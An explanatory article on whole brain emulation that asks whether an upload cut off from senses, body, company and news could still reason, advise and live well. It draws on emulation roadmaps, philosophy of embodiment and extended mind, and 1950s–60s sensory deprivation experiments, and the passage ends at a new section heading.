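# Whether an uploaded mind could still think well, give useful advice and live well without a body or surroundings

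## What an isolated emulation is and what it might lose

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, is a hypothetical way of copying a particular brain into software. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) set out the standard engineering approach, which is to scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on hardware powerful enough for it to behave in essentially the same way as the original brain. The running program is called an emulation or upload.

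Much of the literature asks whether anybody could make such a copy. Even if somebody could, the copy would need something to see, something to move and somebody to talk to, and whoever runs it might provide none of these. An isolated emulation is one that has lost some or all of its links to senses, body, other people and news of the world. Successful copying would not settle whether it could still think well, give useful advice and have a life worth living.

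### From a brain to a running program

To scan the brain, the first step, technicians would fix it chemically to preserve its structure, remove it from the skull, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and image every section under an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so with present methods the person has to be dead by then. The consensus at a 2007 Oxford workshop, which Sandberg and Bostrom drew on, was that the images would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. These images show which neurons connect to which but not how readily each neuron fires, so *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) treats recording activity in living brains as a separate capability the field needs.

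The next step is to build the model. Software follows each nerve fibre from section to section, finds the synapses (the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another), sorts the neurons into types and estimates numbers for each, such as the level of input at which it fires. This produces a database of parts and a set of rules for how each part's state changes over time. Sandberg and Bostrom stress that the builders would have to understand the parts and the rules, but not how the whole brain works. In principle, a team could make a working copy of somebody's memory without knowing how memory works.

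The last step is to run the emulation. The computer applies the rules repeatedly. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, fires or does not, and passes the result on. Depending on the hardware, the emulation can run faster or slower than a living brain, so subjective time, meaning time as the emulation experiences it, can run ahead of the clock or behind it.

### Emulation and simulation

Researchers in this field use "emulation" more strictly than "simulation". A simulation only has to give the same outputs as its target for the same inputs. An emulation must also reproduce the internal chain of causes that produces those outputs, at some chosen level of detail.

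Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions on the sort of topic the diary covers. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. The model can't do this because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

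Sandberg and Bostrom put the same point mathematically. If a system has state $x(t)$ and input $I$ at time $t$, its next state is $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$ and its output is $O(t) = g(x(t))$. A simulation only has to match $O$, while an emulation has to have the same $f$, though its states may be labelled differently. Strictly, no model of a brain could match even the output for long, because brain activity is probably chaotic and tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which is that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise.

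In this notation, isolation changes $I$. The copy has the right $f$ but lacks most of the input $f$ normally works on. A language model trained on a diary computes nothing between prompts, so a month of silence leaves it unchanged. An emulation left running keeps computing all month, and the silence should affect a good copy as it would affect the original brain.

### Where the technology stood in 2026

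No human emulation exists. The human brain model closest to full size dates from 2024, when researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by a researcher who spent a year surveying the field, the model took some ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain time, or 1/120th of natural speed. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its own members and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, where a real one has five to ten times as many, so the model was not a copy of that person's brain. The largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to see synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex. It contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, human checkers had fully corrected the tracing of 104 of them.

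Work on small animals is much further along. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues published the full wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*). Januszewski and Jain call it the largest brain map to date (*A connectomics milestone*, 2026). In October 2026, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues turned a comparable map of a female fly into a running network of 172,433 neurons (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*).

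Models like this are among the most complete, but they still leave out a great deal. A wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, as Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). He wrote the piece after a wave of online videos of virtual flies playing computer games, and he says in it that "we have not uploaded flies". In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), Eon Systems, which joined a fly brain model to a virtual body, lists internal state, learning and hormonal change as largely missing. The Asimov Press essay finds no existing model with all the components that its author thinks any emulation must have. Its author still expects a human emulation within the next few decades.

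No human emulation has ever existed, so all the evidence about isolating one is indirect. It comes from people who have lost some connection to their body or surroundings through injury, illness, experiment or confinement, from brain tissue that stays alive without a body, and from the fly and worm models. If a good copy shares the living brain's $f$, the best available guide is how a living brain behaves when $I$ is poor. This guide is imperfect, because the brain of a person floating in a dark, silent tank still registers their heartbeat, and an emulation could lose even that input.

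### What there is to cut

A living brain has four connections with what lies outside it. The most obvious is sensory input: sight, hearing, touch, smell and taste.

The brain also exchanges signals with the body. It sends commands to the muscles and receives information about where the limbs are and about the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breathing, hunger and temperature. Sensing this internal state is called interoception. Blood brings the brain nutrients, hormones and dissolved gases, mostly without the person noticing, and Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation would need to simulate some of this chemistry.

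The third connection is human company, and the fourth is information about the world, especially about what has happened since the scan. Both reach the brain through the senses, but a person can lose one and keep the other. A prisoner in solitary confinement may still get a daily newspaper, while the crew of a ship that has lost its radio still have each other's company.

Researchers disagree about how much of this an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a full system made up of a brain emulator, a body simulator and an environment simulator. They hold that the two simulators are not necessary for emulation as such, except where the brain needs them to keep working in the short term, but that embodiment and communication are important over longer periods. Their roadmap also assumes what they call brain-centredness, that accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts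 of the body, but not the whole body. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that a mind depends more deeply than this on its body and surroundings. If they are right, which *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) grants is possible, a complete copy would have to include the brain, body and world together, and an emulation of the brain alone would be incomplete whatever conditions it ran in.

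### Degrees of isolation

An emulation can lose any combination of four connections, so "isolated" can describe a wide range of cases. Three cases span most of that range.

| | No input at all | Text channel only | Simulated room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senses | None | Enough to take in words | Sight and sound, perhaps touch |
| Movement and body signals | None, or fixed values | Enough to produce words | A simulated body that moves |
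| Human company | None | By correspondence | None unless somebody visits |
| News of the world | None | Whatever correspondents send | None unless somebody brings it |

The columns are not strictly ordered from worse to better. The emulation in the room has far more to see and do than the one with the text channel, but if nobody visits, it has less company and knows less about the world.

Each case is also less simple than its label suggests. An emulation with "no input" may still include information about the state of the body, such as the level of glucose in the blood. Setting that level to zero would starve the brain rather than isolate it, so somebody has to choose values and hold them constant. The result is closer to a brain in a body frozen at one moment, and it might well matter whether that body was rested or tired, hungry or fed.

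Text raises a different difficulty, because a brain has no direct input for it. The operators could show the emulation a page by feeding the right signals into its model of the optic nerve, or they could have a voice read to it. They could also try to insert the message deeper in the brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom point out that it would then have to make sense as neural signals. To get a reply, the operators must decode the commands that the brain sends to a hand or a tongue. So an emulation with only a text channel still has at least a rudimentary eye and hand, or ear and mouth.

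The simulated room can be crude or detailed. Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that the graphics and physics software of computer games was probably already good enough to test an emulation, but not to keep a person content for years.

Whether an emulation is lonely can also depend on how fast it runs, even if its channel to the outside world stays the same. If it runs a hundred times faster than a living brain, a correspondent who takes an hour to answer keeps it waiting for about four days of subjective time. At the speed of the Fudan model, that hour would feel like half a minute, and the emulation would seem to be in lively conversation.

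### What it might lose

An isolated emulation might lose its ability to reason, its usefulness to other people, or its wellbeing. It could lose any one of these and keep the other two, but they are easy to confuse because they tend to decline together in ordinary life.

An isolated emulation might lose its ability to reason before it loses its ability to give useful advice or live well. For example, the emulation of a retired engineer might be unable to follow a long calculation but still remember where the pipes run under a city and why the builders laid them there. It could be in good spirits and give the water company useful advice.

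An emulation could also stop being useful while still thinking and living well. For example, a tax lawyer's emulation that has had no news since the scan might argue as sharply as the lawyer did and enjoy the work, but its advice would be worthless if the legislature had since rewritten the tax code.

Wellbeing is the hardest of the three to check from outside. A mathematician's emulation might send correct proofs over a text channel for years while being deeply lonely, and its readers would have no reason to suspect this unless they asked.

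The separation is not complete. An emulation that reasons poorly could still be useful in some ways, as the engineer is. But advisory capacity is the ability to understand a question, reason about it soundly and return an answer that others can use, so an emulation that cannot reason has lost it by definition. Sound reasoning does not guarantee good advice, however, as the lawyer shows. Severe distress would probably also damage concentration eventually, though how soon is an empirical question.

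An emulation could also do badly because the copy is faulty rather than because it is isolated. The fly network of Minnick and colleagues shows what such a fault might look like. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, neurons the fly uses to learn about smells. When the team gave every synapse in the model the sign and strength they had read off the map, an odour activated 68% of these cells, and two quite different odours activated mostly the same ones. The response became realistic only after the team reduced one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. A comparable error in a human emulation might look like confusion or dementia, and over a text channel nobody could tell it from the effects of solitude.

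The question of isolation therefore presupposes a good copy. Sandberg and Bostrom's ranked success criteria include a suitable standard, the individual brain emulation, which responds as one particular person would and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. Because a program can run twice from the same starting state, one could in principle test whether a problem comes from isolation or from a bad copy. If the same emulation did well in rich surroundings but badly alone, the scan could not by itself explain the difference.

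## Whether thinking needs a body in principle

If an accurate copy of a brain does badly without a body or surroundings, it might only lack signals that its operators could supply. Or it might lack part of what thinking consists of, in which case the operators would have to copy more than the brain. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a mind needs a body, though mostly about living brains rather than emulations. Their answers lead to different expectations for an emulation that receives no outside signals, one that communicates only by text and one that has a simulated body.

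### The argument that a copy of the brain is enough

The standard argument for emulation is short:

1. Thinking depends on the brain's causal organisation, that is, on which states of its parts bring about which others, and not on what the parts are made of.
2. A good emulation has the same causal organisation as the brain.
3. Therefore a good emulation thinks as the brain does.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) argues that most mental properties are organisational invariants, meaning that they survive every change that preserves the pattern of causes among a system's parts. The paper, written in 1993, is one of the fullest defences of this position. Flying and digestion, like most properties, are not organisational invariants. An aeroplane keeps its causal pattern when it lands, but it is no longer flying. If a surgeon replaced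 a gut bit by bit with metal parts that interacted in the same way, at some point it would stop digesting food.

He relies on the view that a state counts as a belief because of what causes it and what it causes, so a system with the same pattern of causes and effects has the same beliefs. He takes the same view of learning and perception.

Conscious experience needs a separate argument. Chalmers imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same jobs, and supposes that the person ends up seeing blue where they used to see red. Somewhere along the way, there must be two stages that differ in experience but differ in less than a tenth of the brain. If both versions of that tenth were installed with a switch between them, flipping the switch would turn red into blue and back again. But because the two circuits affect the rest of the brain identically, the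 person could not remark on the change or act on it in any way. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that the pattern of causes determines experience too. This won't persuade somebody who thinks that experience could change without the person being able to notice, so the argument is weaker for experience than for belief.

Critics also dispute the claim that an emulation can share the brain's organisation. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, replies to Chalmers that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. A common comparison is with a simulated hurricane, which makes nothing wet. Chalmers answers that a hurricane needs wind and air by definition, so it is not an organisational invariant and simulating its causal structure does not produce one. If thinking is an organisational invariant, a running model with the right causal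 structure actually thinks.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma try to make "the right causes inside it" exact. Their toy example has two internal variables, $x$ and $y$, and an input $u$, each of which is 0 or 1:

$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t \oplus u_t$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match, and the output is $x$. A chip with two memory cells that follow these rules gives the right output for any series of inputs. So does a giant table that lists the right output for every possible series. But if an engineer forces $y$ to 1 in the chip, everything afterwards changes as it would in the original, while the table has no $y$ to force. Kanai and Ma count only the chip as realising the original's organisation. They prove that if consciousness depends on such organisation alone, any system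 that realises it has the same conscious properties. The proof is nearly immediate from the definitions, as they say, but it means that a critic who calls an emulation "just a simulation" now has to name the structure it lacks.

### Where the inputs come in

None of this concerns isolation, which leaves $f$ intact but removes most of $I$. In Chalmers's definition of a computation, too, each rule determines what the system does in a given state on a given input. An isolated emulation obeys all of these rules, but most of them never apply because their inputs never arrive.

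In the toy system, if $u$ is always 0, the rules only swap $x$ and $y$. A system that starts with both at 0 stays there forever, and one that starts with a 1 and a 0 alternates between two states. With varied input, it can reach all four. So even a chip with flawless organisation visits at most half of its states if its input is always 0. A brain generates a lot of activity by itself, so it need not get stuck like this, but we can't tell from its organisation alone whether it would.

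The copy argument should therefore conclude only that a good emulation thinks as the brain does when both receive the same inputs. An isolated emulation would go on reasoning only as long as the original brain would if equally deprived of input, whether that is a week or years of subjective time.

Chalmers also makes an exception for mental properties that depend partly on the surroundings. A person who knows something is true stops knowing it if they move to a place where it is false, even if nothing changes in their head. The tax lawyer's emulation likewise stops knowing the tax rate when the legislature changes it.

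Operators also could not restore the missing inputs simply by playing back a recording. Much of what a brain receives depends on what it has just done. For example, when the eyes turn, the image shifts. If $O(t)$ is the brain's output and $w(t)$ is the state of the body and surroundings, the brain's next input is roughly $I(t+1) = h(O(t), w(t))$, where $h$ describes how the body and world respond to that output. Isolation removes both $I$ and $h$, and a recording would replace only $I$, using inputs from an earlier occasion.

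### Causal and constitutive dependence

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that the body affects thinking, but they disagree about whether thinking depends on it causally or constitutively. A violinist depends causally on a meal before a concert, which provides energy that any nourishing food could supply. The violinist depends constitutively on the violin, because it is part of the playing. If thinking depends causally on the body, any source of the right signals would do. If the dependence is constitutive, a brain alone would not have the whole mind.

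Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, trace the distinction between what causes an experience and what makes it up through a dispute between the philosophers Alva Noë and Ned Block. Noë holds that perceiving is a bodily skill. Seeing a cup, for example, means exploring it and knowing how its appearance would change if one leaned to the left. Block replies that Noë has confused the cause of the experience with the experience itself. Moving around a cup helps to produce a certain brain state, but the experience would be the same however that state came about. On Block's view, this would be true even of a brain assembled in empty space by chance movements of particles.

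The philosopher Andy Clark has a different reason for placing conscious experience in the brain. He thinks experience may need neurons to fire together with millisecond precision, and that the body passes on only slower signals. Hanna, in *Minding the body*, summarises Clark's position as the view that neural mechanisms constitute consciousness, while the rest of the body and the world only support and trigger it. Thompson and Cosmelli object that light gets through the eye in a fraction of the time that neurons need to build up coordinated activity, so the body is not the slow part. They add that even if experience requires fast processes in the brain, those processes might not be enough for it, which seems right, because the speed of a process doesn't show whether it is sufficient for experience.

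### What it would take to keep a brain in a vat

The brain in a vat is a standard philosophical thought experiment in which scientists remove a brain, keep it alive in a tank and feed it signals from a computer, supposedly giving it the same experiences as before. Thompson and Cosmelli ask what the scientists would have to build.

Anyone keeping a brain alive outside a body would need fluid to cushion it and carry away waste, and a circulation to bring it oxygen and glucose. The circulation could not run at a fixed rate, because blood flow has to increase wherever and whenever neurons become active. The brain constantly generates its own activity, so a technician could not set the supply in advance. The support system would have to respond to the brain from moment to moment, while the brain kept the support system within its working range, as brain and body do for each other now.

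Scientists keeping a brain alive without its body would also have to supply its experiences. Their equipment would have to stimulate every fibre of the optic nerve and update the signal whenever the brain tried to move its eyes. The equipment could not store a response to every possible movement, because there are too many. Every signal would also upset the chemical balance that the support system maintains. Thompson and Cosmelli conclude that the brain would have to control its own sense organs and muscles, though these could be artificial.

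Thompson and Cosmelli propose that, until somebody shows otherwise, we assume by default that any vat that can keep a brain thinking is a substitute body. They define a body as a system that keeps itself going and controls its own contact with the world, and a brain in a working vat is part of such a system.

One reply is that this only proves that a brain needs certain signals. The neurologist Antonio Damasio suspected that a brain with realistic body-like inputs would have some mind, but doubted that it would be normal. The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro objected that if the inputs are exactly right, there is no clear reason why the mind would not be normal, and if they can't be exactly right, the thought experiment can't be set up. Thompson and Cosmelli answer that identical inputs do not guarantee identical states, because small differences grow in a system like the brain and most of the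 brain's inputs result from its own unpredictable activity.

This answer shows that the brain in the vat would come to differ from its embodied double, but not that it would think any worse, since two living people who started out identical would come to differ too. Thompson and Cosmelli leave open whether inputs short of an exact match could sustain some kind of consciousness.

There is a larger gap between their engineering argument and their conclusion that we should expect the body to be part of the basis of consciousness. They accept that brain states might determine experience even if nobody could ever separate a brain from a body. But they argue that if brain and body always vary together, neuroscientists have no good reason to look for an explanation of experience in the brain alone. To support a stronger claim, they compare a brain without a body to a stomach without one, which might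 go through all the right motions but would not be digesting. Chalmers, however, contrasts thinking with digestion, which he says is not an organisational invariant. The comparison will therefore persuade only someone who already believes that thinking isn't one either.

How much of Thompson and Cosmelli's argument applies to software depends on how strictly it is read. An emulation cannot die of a poor blood supply unless its programmers write that in. They could give every model neuron unlimited energy, or write code that adjusts a simulated blood flow to neural activity. Thompson and Cosmelli say that a substitute body must resemble ours in its functional organisation, not its material, so perhaps that code would count as part of a body. On this lenient reading, their argument describes what the emulation's builders must include. But they also say that the brain's sense organs and muscles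 must be "real (synthetic, not virtual)". On a strict reading, a simulated body does not count as a body, and neither does a program that runs only while somebody else maintains the computer.

### Enactive accounts of mind

Thompson and Cosmelli's argument belongs to the enactive approach, whose supporters see the mind as something a living creature does. In *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*, Thompson relates mental life to three levels of bodily activity: regulating the body itself, sensing and moving, and interacting with other people. An emulation with no input would lose all three. In *The brain as part of an enactive system*, Gallagher, Hutto and colleagues argue that the brain works as it does because it evolved in a body that stands upright, has hands that grasp in certain ways, and deals with other people.

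This last claim is compatible with mere causal dependence, because a brain could owe its design to hands and still manage without them, at least for a while. The better argument for constitutive dependence is Thompson and Cosmelli's reply to the philosopher Jesse Prinz. Prinz points out that nobody has found cells outside the brain whose activity tracks the content of experience, that damage to the relevant part of the brain removes an experience, and that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. These findings suggest that experience is in the brain. In their reply, Thompson and Cosmelli say that the findings concern which experience a person has. Everybody in the experiments was already awake, in a living body, so the results cannot show that neurons suffice for being conscious at all. Thompson and Cosmelli add that the structures that seem to matter most for being conscious lie deep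 in the brain and also help to regulate the body.

The reply weakens Prinz's case but doesn't establish the opposite. A brain region can regulate the heart and also be needed for consciousness without the heart being part of consciousness.

Thompson and Cosmelli write about consciousness, so one could accept their view and still expect an isolated emulation to solve equations without being aware of anything. But *Making sense of sense making*, another enactive work, argues that cognition itself depends on the activity of beings that generate and sustain themselves, and that things have meaning and value for these beings because they have to sustain themselves. If that is right, a program that doesn't have to sustain itself could not think, because nothing would have meaning for it.

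### Otto's notebook

One can also hold that part of the mind lies outside the head without holding that a mind must be alive or made of flesh. Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue for this in *The Extended Mind* with the example of two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook, which he always carries. He looks up the museum in the notebook, reads "53rd Street" and walks there too.

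Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what her memory does for her. They then imagine a Twin Otto whose body is identical to Otto's but whose notebook wrongly says 51st Street, so he walks there instead. They conclude that the belief cannot be in the brain alone, since the two men have identical brains but different beliefs.

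Suppose somebody scans Otto's brain and runs the emulation. It would want to see the exhibition and remember owning a notebook, but it would not know where the museum is. Nobody could tell from the scan whether the brain had belonged to Otto or to Twin Otto.

Clark and Chalmers answer the objection that anybody could take Otto's notebook away, while Inga's memory goes wherever she does, by pointing out that Inga also loses access to her memory when she is asleep or drunk. In their view, the information has to be available when it is needed, and they list the features that make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at it easily, and he immediately trusts what it says. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this is required. They grant that there might be a problem for their claim if the notebook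 were often missing when Otto needed it, and for an emulation that never sees the notebook again, it would always be missing.

People without Alzheimer's also rely on their surroundings. Clark and Chalmers cite research by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio on the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player needs about 1,000 milliseconds to rotate a shape mentally, but only about 300 to choose the rotation button and turn the shape on screen, and players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. People can also rely on each other. The basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered names at gatherings, so his wife remembered them for him, and an emulation of him alone would have lost most of those names.

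A critic can insist that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers think this description is needlessly complicated, and for Otto it may be. The choice of description makes no practical difference to the emulation, which cannot find the museum without the notebook but could find it with a copy. The copy would have to be quick to consult, because a fast-running emulation that waited days of subjective time for each answer would be worse off than Otto.

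Clark and Chalmers allow that experience may be wholly internal, so an isolated emulation could have a complete stream of experience and still lack many of the beliefs and skills of the person scanned. On the enactive view, isolation threatens the experience itself.

### Is the body the main obstacle?

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum calls embodiment "a small roadblock at most" and thinks emulation has worse problems. He argues that anyone able to copy a brain could easily add substitutes for perception and movement, and some objects to interact with. This is a reasonable point about what is possible, but it doesn't help an emulation whose operators haven't added them.

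He is more worried about chemistry. A wiring map leaves out serotonin, dopamine, hormones and other substances that change how neurons behave. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, such substances affect every neuron and synapse and can switch whole circuits on or off. A drug can make somebody calm or excited, probably without altering the wiring. So either the emulation must include detail well below the level of the neuron, which makes it far harder to build, or consciousness depends on the biological material itself, in which case no program will have it.

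He follows the second possibility through several conditional steps. If consciousness needs the right biology, an emulation feels nothing. If desire requires feeling, the emulation also wants nothing. And if beliefs are partly defined by how they combine with desires to cause action, it may not believe anything either. It would then be a giant calculator that nobody knew how to motivate. An isolated emulation would be especially badly off, since it would have no one to prompt it.

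Each step is open to doubt, and Mandelbaum does not claim that the biological theory is true. He describes two rival theories that a program could in principle satisfy. On one, a mental state is conscious when the mind has a thought about it, and on the other, when many of the mind's processes can use it. His chemical objection is also strongest against copies made from wiring maps alone, and Sandberg and Bostrom already expected to simulate some chemistry. The objection still involves the body, however, because cortisol and testosterone come mostly from glands outside the skull. The operators of an isolated emulation would have to choose the levels of these hormones, along with other bodily values.

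Block's views show that needing a body is different from needing biology. He holds that nothing outside the brain is part of experience, but he also argues for the biological theory. If both views are right, a living brain in a vat could be conscious, while an emulation might not be, however good its simulated body.

### Contact with a world instead of a body

The most direct recent argument that intelligence does not need a body comes from research on artificial intelligence. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) defines intelligence as having motivation and being able to predict, understand cause and effect, and learn from experience. It then examines what each of these requires.

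Ma and Narayanan say that prediction needs neither a body nor any contact with what the symbols stand for, because language models predict text very well from text alone. They say that having goals, understanding causes and learning do need grounding, which means that symbols get their meaning from consistent ties to something outside them. To have a goal, an agent must rank some states above others, and a system that only shuffles symbols has no basis for the ranking. To understand causes, it must act and see what changes. To learn, it must be able to tell whether things went better or worse. But the world in which it acts can be digital. Programs have learned by trial and error to play chess and Go better than any human, without a physical board. Ma and Narayanan imagine a language model that earns money online by selling code and data processing, with a human helper who transfers funds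 and gets it past checks for bots.

Some object that all known intelligence evolved to keep a body alive. One reply is that survival is just a hard, long-lasting goal in a complicated environment, and that another such goal might serve just as well.

Ma and Narayanan's conclusion is less opposed to the embodied view than their title suggests. By embodiment they mean being located in the physical world, so they count an agent that senses and acts inside a computer as having no body. Thompson and Cosmelli might say that such an agent has the beginnings of a body. The conclusion also depends on a definition of intelligence that leaves out feeling and consciousness, and Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to a different conclusion.

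Interaction would still matter to an emulation, even though a lifetime of contact with the world had already grounded its concepts. A retired engineer's idea of a valve comes from handling valves, and isolation would not erase that history. But with no input at all, the engineer's emulation could not test a new idea about valves or learn that an old one was wrong. A text channel could restore some of this ability if the emulation could ask somebody to try things and report back.

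### What each view predicts

People who hold these views disagree most about an emulation with a simulated body and least about one with no input, which none of them expects to keep everything the person had.

| View | No input | Text only | Simulated body |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain does the thinking and the body supplies signals | Does what a living brain would do in equal silence | Thinks well if words supply enough of the right signals | Thinks normally if the signals are right |
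| Extended mind | Keeps what was in the head, loses what relied on tools and people | Recovers some of it if replies are quick and trusted | Recovers most of it if the tools and people are there too |
| Enactive, lenient reading | No mind, or a badly incomplete one | Doubtful, since the body is so slight | A whole mind is possible |
| Enactive, strict reading | No mind | No mind | No mind, however lifelike the behaviour |
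| Grounding without a body | Old concepts, but no new learning from the world | Intelligent if it can act and see results | Intelligent |
| Consciousness needs biology | No experience | No experience | No experience |

Kanai and Ma try to accommodate several of these views. They require a copy to include every variable that belongs to the relevant organisation, whether it is in the brain, the body or the world. They can therefore accept constitutive dependence and still hold that a program could have a mind. This answers the lenient enactive view, but not the view that a creature must really keep itself alive, unless keeping itself alive is also a pattern that software can have.

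### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Whether thinking causally depends on a body or surroundings is an empirical question. Studies of people who have lost their sight, movement or contact with others can show which signals thinking needs and how long it lasts without them. Researchers can also look for "islands of awareness", conscious brain tissue that has no link to the body or the world.

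A finding of that kind would also count against Thompson and Cosmelli. They could not dismiss it by calling any working support system a body, because they define a body as something that sustains itself and controls its own contact with the world. A brain that stayed conscious on a pump run by technicians, with no senses or muscles, would have no body in that sense. But it would be hard to know that the brain was conscious, since it could not tell anyone.

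If human emulations existed, researchers could start the same saved copy many times and change one part of its simulated body in each run. They might hold the blood chemistry constant in one run and let it respond to the brain in another. This would show which parts the emulation's reasoning needs, but not whether those parts cause the reasoning or are part of it, because on either view the reasoning fails without them. Even if a very crude substitute body worked as well as a detailed one, someone who thinks the body is part of reasoning could say that the crude one still counts as a body. For reasoning, the remaining dispute is then mostly about what to call a body or a mind.

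The disagreement about consciousness is about more than the meaning of a word. A functionalist and a strict enactivist could both expect an emulation in a good simulated body to talk sensibly and say that it was happy, and still disagree about whether it was conscious. In Chalmers's thought experiment, switching between neurons and chips makes no difference to behaviour by design, so no behavioural test could confirm his conclusion. Kanai and Ma would ask the critic to name the structure that the emulation lacks, so that researchers could check for it. But they acknowledge that they have no general method for finding the relevant structure in a real system, and no rule for choosing the scale at which to look.

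## The effects of losing sensory input

People often argue that an uploaded mind without senses would soon go mad. According to an article in The Conversation, the quickest way to build one would be to leave out the sense organs and treat every sensory neuron as permanently silent. The article rejects this approach because of experiments in which students lay with most of their senses blocked. It reports that most gave up after two or three days because they could no longer think coherently and had begun to hallucinate. An upload would therefore need an artificial body to stay sane.

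Sensory deprivation experiments on students at McGill University in Montreal in the 1950s produced hallucinations and lower test scores. But the students always received some sensory input, and other laboratories could not reproduce some of the most dramatic results.

### The McGill experiments

The article names the CIA as the funder, but according to Scientific American, the money came from a grant that the McGill psychologist Donald Hebb obtained in 1951 from the Defense Research Board of Canada. Zubek (1972) reviewed two decades of this research in *Efectos conductuales y fisiológicos de la privación senso-perceptiva prolongada*. He explains that Hebb's group wanted to understand the "brainwashing" of prisoners in the Korean War and why attention lapses during monotonous work such as watching a radar screen.

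*Effects of Decreased Variation in the Sensory Environment* (Bexton, Heron and Scott, 1954) reported the first results. *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (Doane, 1955) used almost the same procedure on 13 male students and re-examined the records of 29 earlier volunteers.

A typical volunteer earned $20 a day for lying on a comfortable bed in a small, constantly lit cubicle. He wore a translucent mask that let in light but no shapes. Cotton gloves and cardboard cuffs that extended past his fingertips limited what he could feel, and the hum of fans and an air conditioner drowned out most other sounds. Three times a day he sat on the edge of the bed to eat, with a cigarette afterwards, and he could talk to the experimenters through a microphone.

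Volunteers could leave whenever they liked. Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, a news report from the period, describes some who quit after one day and others who lasted six. Doane lists how long 18 of the 29 earlier volunteers stayed, and ten of them spent more than three days in the cubicle. The 18 were the people whose hallucinations he could date, so they may have stayed longer than the rest. Still, the figures give little support to the claim that most volunteers gave up after two or three days.

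### Which kinds of thinking got worse

The McGill volunteers said they could not concentrate or think clearly. They became restless and irritable, and some brooded over imagined injustices. Their scores fell on some mental tests but not on others. Zubek, who ran an isolation laboratory at the University of Manitoba, found that which scores fell depended on how he blocked the senses. In separate experiments, he gave the same tests to volunteers who spent a week in diffuse light and steady noise, much as at McGill, and to volunteers who spent a week in darkness and silence.

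| Condition | Worse | Unchanged | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse light and steady noise, several days (McGill) | Verbal fluency, anagrams, number tasks | Repeating digits, learning associations | None reported |
| Diffuse light and steady noise, 7 days (Manitoba) | Arithmetic, numerical and abstract reasoning, verbal fluency, spatial visualisation, recognising figures | Repeating digits, rote verbal learning | None reported |
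| Darkness and silence, 7 days (Manitoba) | Remembering and recognising nonsense syllables | The other tests | None reported |
| Darkness and silence, 1 to 2 days (several laboratories) | Length of invented stories | Not listed | Rote learning, memory for prose |

The psychologist Peter Suedfeld and his colleagues described a scene to volunteers before and after a day of darkness and silence, and each time asked for the most detailed story they could invent. The isolated volunteers' second stories were at least a third shorter than their first, while the control group's stayed the same length. Suedfeld later proposed that the structure of a task determines how isolation affects performance. People do as well as before, or better, on well-practised tasks with one right answer, and worst on open-ended ones.

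His explanation is that isolation creates a craving for stimulation, which raises a person's drive. Moderate drive improves performance and high drive harms it, and the harm begins at a lower level of drive when the task is complex. This would explain why volunteers generally scored worse during isolation than just after it, and why those who exercised or heard something meaningful during isolation lost less of their ability. Zubek objects that the theory ignores how long the isolation lasts and what kind it is. The physiological evidence is also mixed. Isolated people's brain waves slow down, which suggests lower arousal, but the electrical resistance of their skin falls, which suggests higher arousal.

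A much larger experiment on soldiers showed the same basic pattern. In *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (1966), Myers, Murphy and colleagues randomly assigned 176 volunteers to spend up to four days in a dark, quiet cubicle and another 176 to ordinary life on the base. The isolated men did worse on complex mental tasks and better on simple ones, including listening for an occasional signal.

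If an emulation followed the same pattern, it would remain a good source of facts for longer than it remained a good planner. The men's test scores fell in these experiments, but none of them became unable to think. They could still follow instructions, take tests and ask to be let out.

### Whether isolated people are easier to persuade

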